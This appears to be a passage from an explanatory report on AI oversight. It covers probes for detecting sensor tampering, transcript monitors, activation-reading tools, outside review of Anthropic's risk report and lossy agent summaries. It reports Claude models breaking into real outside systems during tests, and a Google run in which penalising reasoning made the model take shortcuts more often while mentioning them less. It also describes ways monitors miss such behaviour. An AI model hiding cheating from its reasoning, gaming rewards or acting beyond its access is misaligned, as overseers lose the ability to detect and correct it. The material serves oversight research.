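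They first trained language models, with between 350 million and 7 billion weights, to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in the models' internal numbers. The most successful method used a probe, a simple classifier that reads these numbers. They trained the probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradicted one another, such as a vault that measured as hard as a diamond but not as shiny. Then they applied it to examples whose measurements all looked good, hoping that the internal numbers for a successful fake would resemble those for a botched one. They used a second kind of probe to look for good results that seemed unlike the trusted ones. For a third kind, they first removed the information about whether the measurements looked good, so that the probe had to rely on something else.

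Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing scores 50 per cent. On the vault programs, four methods clearly beat the simple baselines, but the paper is inconsistent about whether they came close to a probe trained on the right answers. On the stories, the contradiction probe did best but was far from perfect, and some baselines rated fakes above real successes. The contradiction probe also helped somewhat on the rewritten texts. On the computer programs, which were the most realistic, no method beat the simplest baselines.

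Roger and colleagues gave two reasons for expecting tampering to be easier to detect than latent knowledge in general. The first is that failed attempts at tampering leave evidence. If someone fakes the feed from only one of two cameras, the videos don't match. If a diamond is gone and no one has tampered with either feed, it is missing from both videos.

Suppose a thief has to fake three sensors and succeeds with each 80 per cent of the time. All three fakes work in 51 per cent of attempts, and the sensors disagree in 48 per cent, which gives a detector many examples to learn from. If the thief's success rate rises to 99 per cent, the sensors disagree in only 3 per cent of attempts. A model rewarded in training for good measurements will also tend to get better at tampering, so the examples the detector needs become rare. Roger and colleagues suggest having people write examples of partial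 tampering, or deliberately training a model to tamper somewhere safe.

Their other reason is that real and faked measurements agree for different reasons. When the diamond is there, it causes both its shine and its hardness, so a model that predicts the two readings probably infers them from the diamond's presence. When someone has faked the readings, a detector might notice that the model reached its prediction in an unusual way. This depends on the model computing something like "the diamond is there" as a separate step, which the researchers call speculative. They also point out that the method has trouble when someone other than the AI system tries to tamper. If a thief attacks the cameras, the model may show the same signs of an attempted fake whether the attack works or the AI system stops it.

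The experiments were also easier than real oversight because the fakes came from fixed collections and no model had been trained to avoid the detector. The language models were tiny by today's standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. For some of the collections, Roger and colleagues could have directly asked GPT-4, which supplied the "right" answers for the stories. They chose not to because a model that can extract more from the evidence than people can is likely to answer a direct question with what people would believe.

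### AI systems that check other AI systems

Overseers face a version of the vault problem when they judge the conduct of AI agents, which now write software and run experiments for hours at a time. The software that runs an agent keeps a transcript of its instructions, written reasoning, commands and their results. Another model, the monitor, reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and people read some of the flagged transcripts. The transcript is the raw data, and the monitor is the model that processes it. Because the agent writes part of the transcript, the monitor also has to handle untrusted text.

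Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes security tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts with the help of an AI agent and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident.

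Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others that were similar or worse.

Finding the four known incidents is a useful but weak check. If each detection is independent, a search that misses one incident in five still has a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of finding all four. The four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, which probably made them look alike. And Claude never saw the 472 million transcripts that the first stage had passed over.

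### What happens when training penalises admissions

Monitors get much of their evidence from a model's written reasoning, where models sometimes write openly that they are about to cheat. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that damaged this evidence. The run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly) to the model's written reasoning.

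Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

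If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model mentioned fell from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. An overseer who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10 per cent improvement, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a much larger improvement, even though the model was cheating a quarter more often.

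In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the process that assigned rewards, and the wording stayed about the same throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the omission. But it was one small run and not part of any model Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

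The run resembles the training of a reporter in the vault. The penalty depended on what the model wrote, so the model could avoid it by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and it did the latter.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Written reasoning may become less informative even if nobody penalises it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to aim mainly for a full account of how neural networks work, but in December 2026 it announced that it now concentrates on tools that can help with safety within about 18 months. These include monitors that examine a model's activations, the numbers the network computes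 as it processes text.

One such tool turns activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to examine. The first copy, V, receives an activation a and writes a description of it. The second, R, receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both copies for making

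R(V(a)) as close as possible to a.

A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so V learns to include it. People don't supply any answers, so training doesn't directly reward V for predicting what a person would believe, which was the problem in the vault example.

The researchers used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although the model had not written this anywhere. The researchers confirmed such findings with other methods. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a model deliberately trained to misbehave, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

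However, training rewards accurate reconstruction whether or not the description is true. If R ignores a false detail, training does not penalize V for including it. The two copies could also come to give a phrase a meaning that only they share, which would mislead a person who read it normally. The description is also the output of a processing model, so it can contain hallucinations like any other such output.

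Even a perfect description of the model's activations would describe the model, not the vault. If the picture in front of the lens has fooled the model too, the model's activations represent a diamond, and the tool will correctly report that they do.

Other tools produce only a list of concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to make these lists. In their tests, it was better at finding the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. A list containing "camera" and "fake" would give an overseer a reason to look at the footage, but it wouldn't establish that the camera was showing a fake.

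Anthropic already runs monitors based on translated activations. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Reviewing a company's own account

An outside reviewer may see neither the activations nor the transcripts. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, was low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's own report.

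Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Although the reviewers had limited access, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR states that it made no redactions and changed none of its conclusions. METR expects later reviews to have better terms.

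Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review may catch gaps in the argument, but models often share errors, so it is weak evidence that a fault is absent if Claude might have that fault itself.

Cotra, who co-wrote the 2021 report about the vault, thinks access is not the only difficulty. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Checking a company's summary against its records would show whether it reported the scores accurately, but not what the scores measure.

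### What summaries leave out

Summaries can also leave out important information when nobody is trying to hide it. An agent that works for hours produces more text than it can process at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test in which such summaries kept an average of 17 per cent of the user's constraints, such as an instruction not to touch a certain folder. Agents working from the shortened transcripts usually did worse than agents with complete ones.

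Rewriting results seems to do more damage than openly leaving them out. In a separate test on programming tasks, software that replaced old results with a placeholder did as well as software that summarised them, and cost less. Omission may do less damage because a placeholder marks where something is missing.

Summaries can also make a claim stronger than its source allows. Agents often store short notes for later use and merge them from time to time. In 48 of the 49 combinations of model and memory system in tests that Shah and Kathrotia describe, merging kept a claim but lost the limits on how far anyone should rely on it. In the storage hall, "a visitor wrote that the inspectorate had approved the delivery" might become "the inspectorate approved the delivery". The unauthorised actions that had followed from such notes stopped when the researchers labelled each stored note with how much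 authority its source had.

A monitor may also have to grade a summary written by a copy of itself. Language models tend to favour their own output, so the overseer should expect the grade to be too high.

Models also struggle to find the cause of a failure. On one set of logs from groups of AI agents, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible in only 14.2 per cent of cases. Newer models have probably improved on this, but the logs may lack information that no summariser can recover. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study which found that existing agent logs rarely recorded whether anyone had approved an action and never recorded when it happened.

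### Keeping a summary open to checking

An overseer can rely on a model's summary for most of the record and check parts of it against the original, provided that the original exists and the summary makes it easy to find. People who defend summaries say that there is no alternative, which is true only in the sense that nobody can read everything. If a person needed ten minutes to read a transcript, the 9.2 million that Claude reviewed would take about 850 people a year, and all 481 million would take more than 44,000.

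A summary can link each statement to the records that support it. Shah and Kathrotia propose that the software around an agent log each transfer of information, for example when a summary replaces part of a transcript. The log entry contains a hash of the full transcript and a pointer to it, and the log is hash-chained and can't be changed by the agent. In 240 test runs with deliberately introduced faults, these entries helped trace the causes and exposed violations that ordinary logs of the agent's commands had missed.

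Like citations of log fields, links help against invented statements but not against omissions, since a sentence the model left out has no link to follow.

To catch omissions, the overseer needs a list of what the summary should contain, drawn up before the model writes it. Shah and Kathrotia recommend this for user constraints, which the software collects before the agent reads anything from outside. After each summary, a model checks whether every constraint is still there, and a fixed rule blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The checking model can make mistakes, so the software also stores the instructions it was given and its answer for someone to examine later.

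An overseer can check parts of the record that no list anticipated by reading original transcripts at random. The overseer should choose them after the monitor's verdicts are final, and should include transcripts that the monitor judged harmless. If 3,000 random transcripts from that group contain no violation, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 transcripts in the group contain one. If a company has 472 million unflagged transcripts, several hundred thousand could still contain violations. Random reading can therefore reveal that a monitor regularly overlooks something, but it is unlikely to find something as rare as four break-ins.

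An overseer can measure the monitor more directly by mixing in transcripts with known violations. If the monitor catches 90 of 100, its true detection rate for violations of that kind is probably between about 82 and 95 per cent, which is far more informative than finding four incidents out of four. The result applies to real violations only if the planted ones are as hard to spot, and nobody knows how hard the undiscovered ones are.

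In the storage hall, ordinary code could add a few lines alongside the language model's sentence: 720 frames received, no door openings, and a highest score for a person of 0.48 at 3:10 a.m., with a link to the raw frame. The inspector could read these lines in seconds, then open that frame, number 550, and look at the shape by the door.
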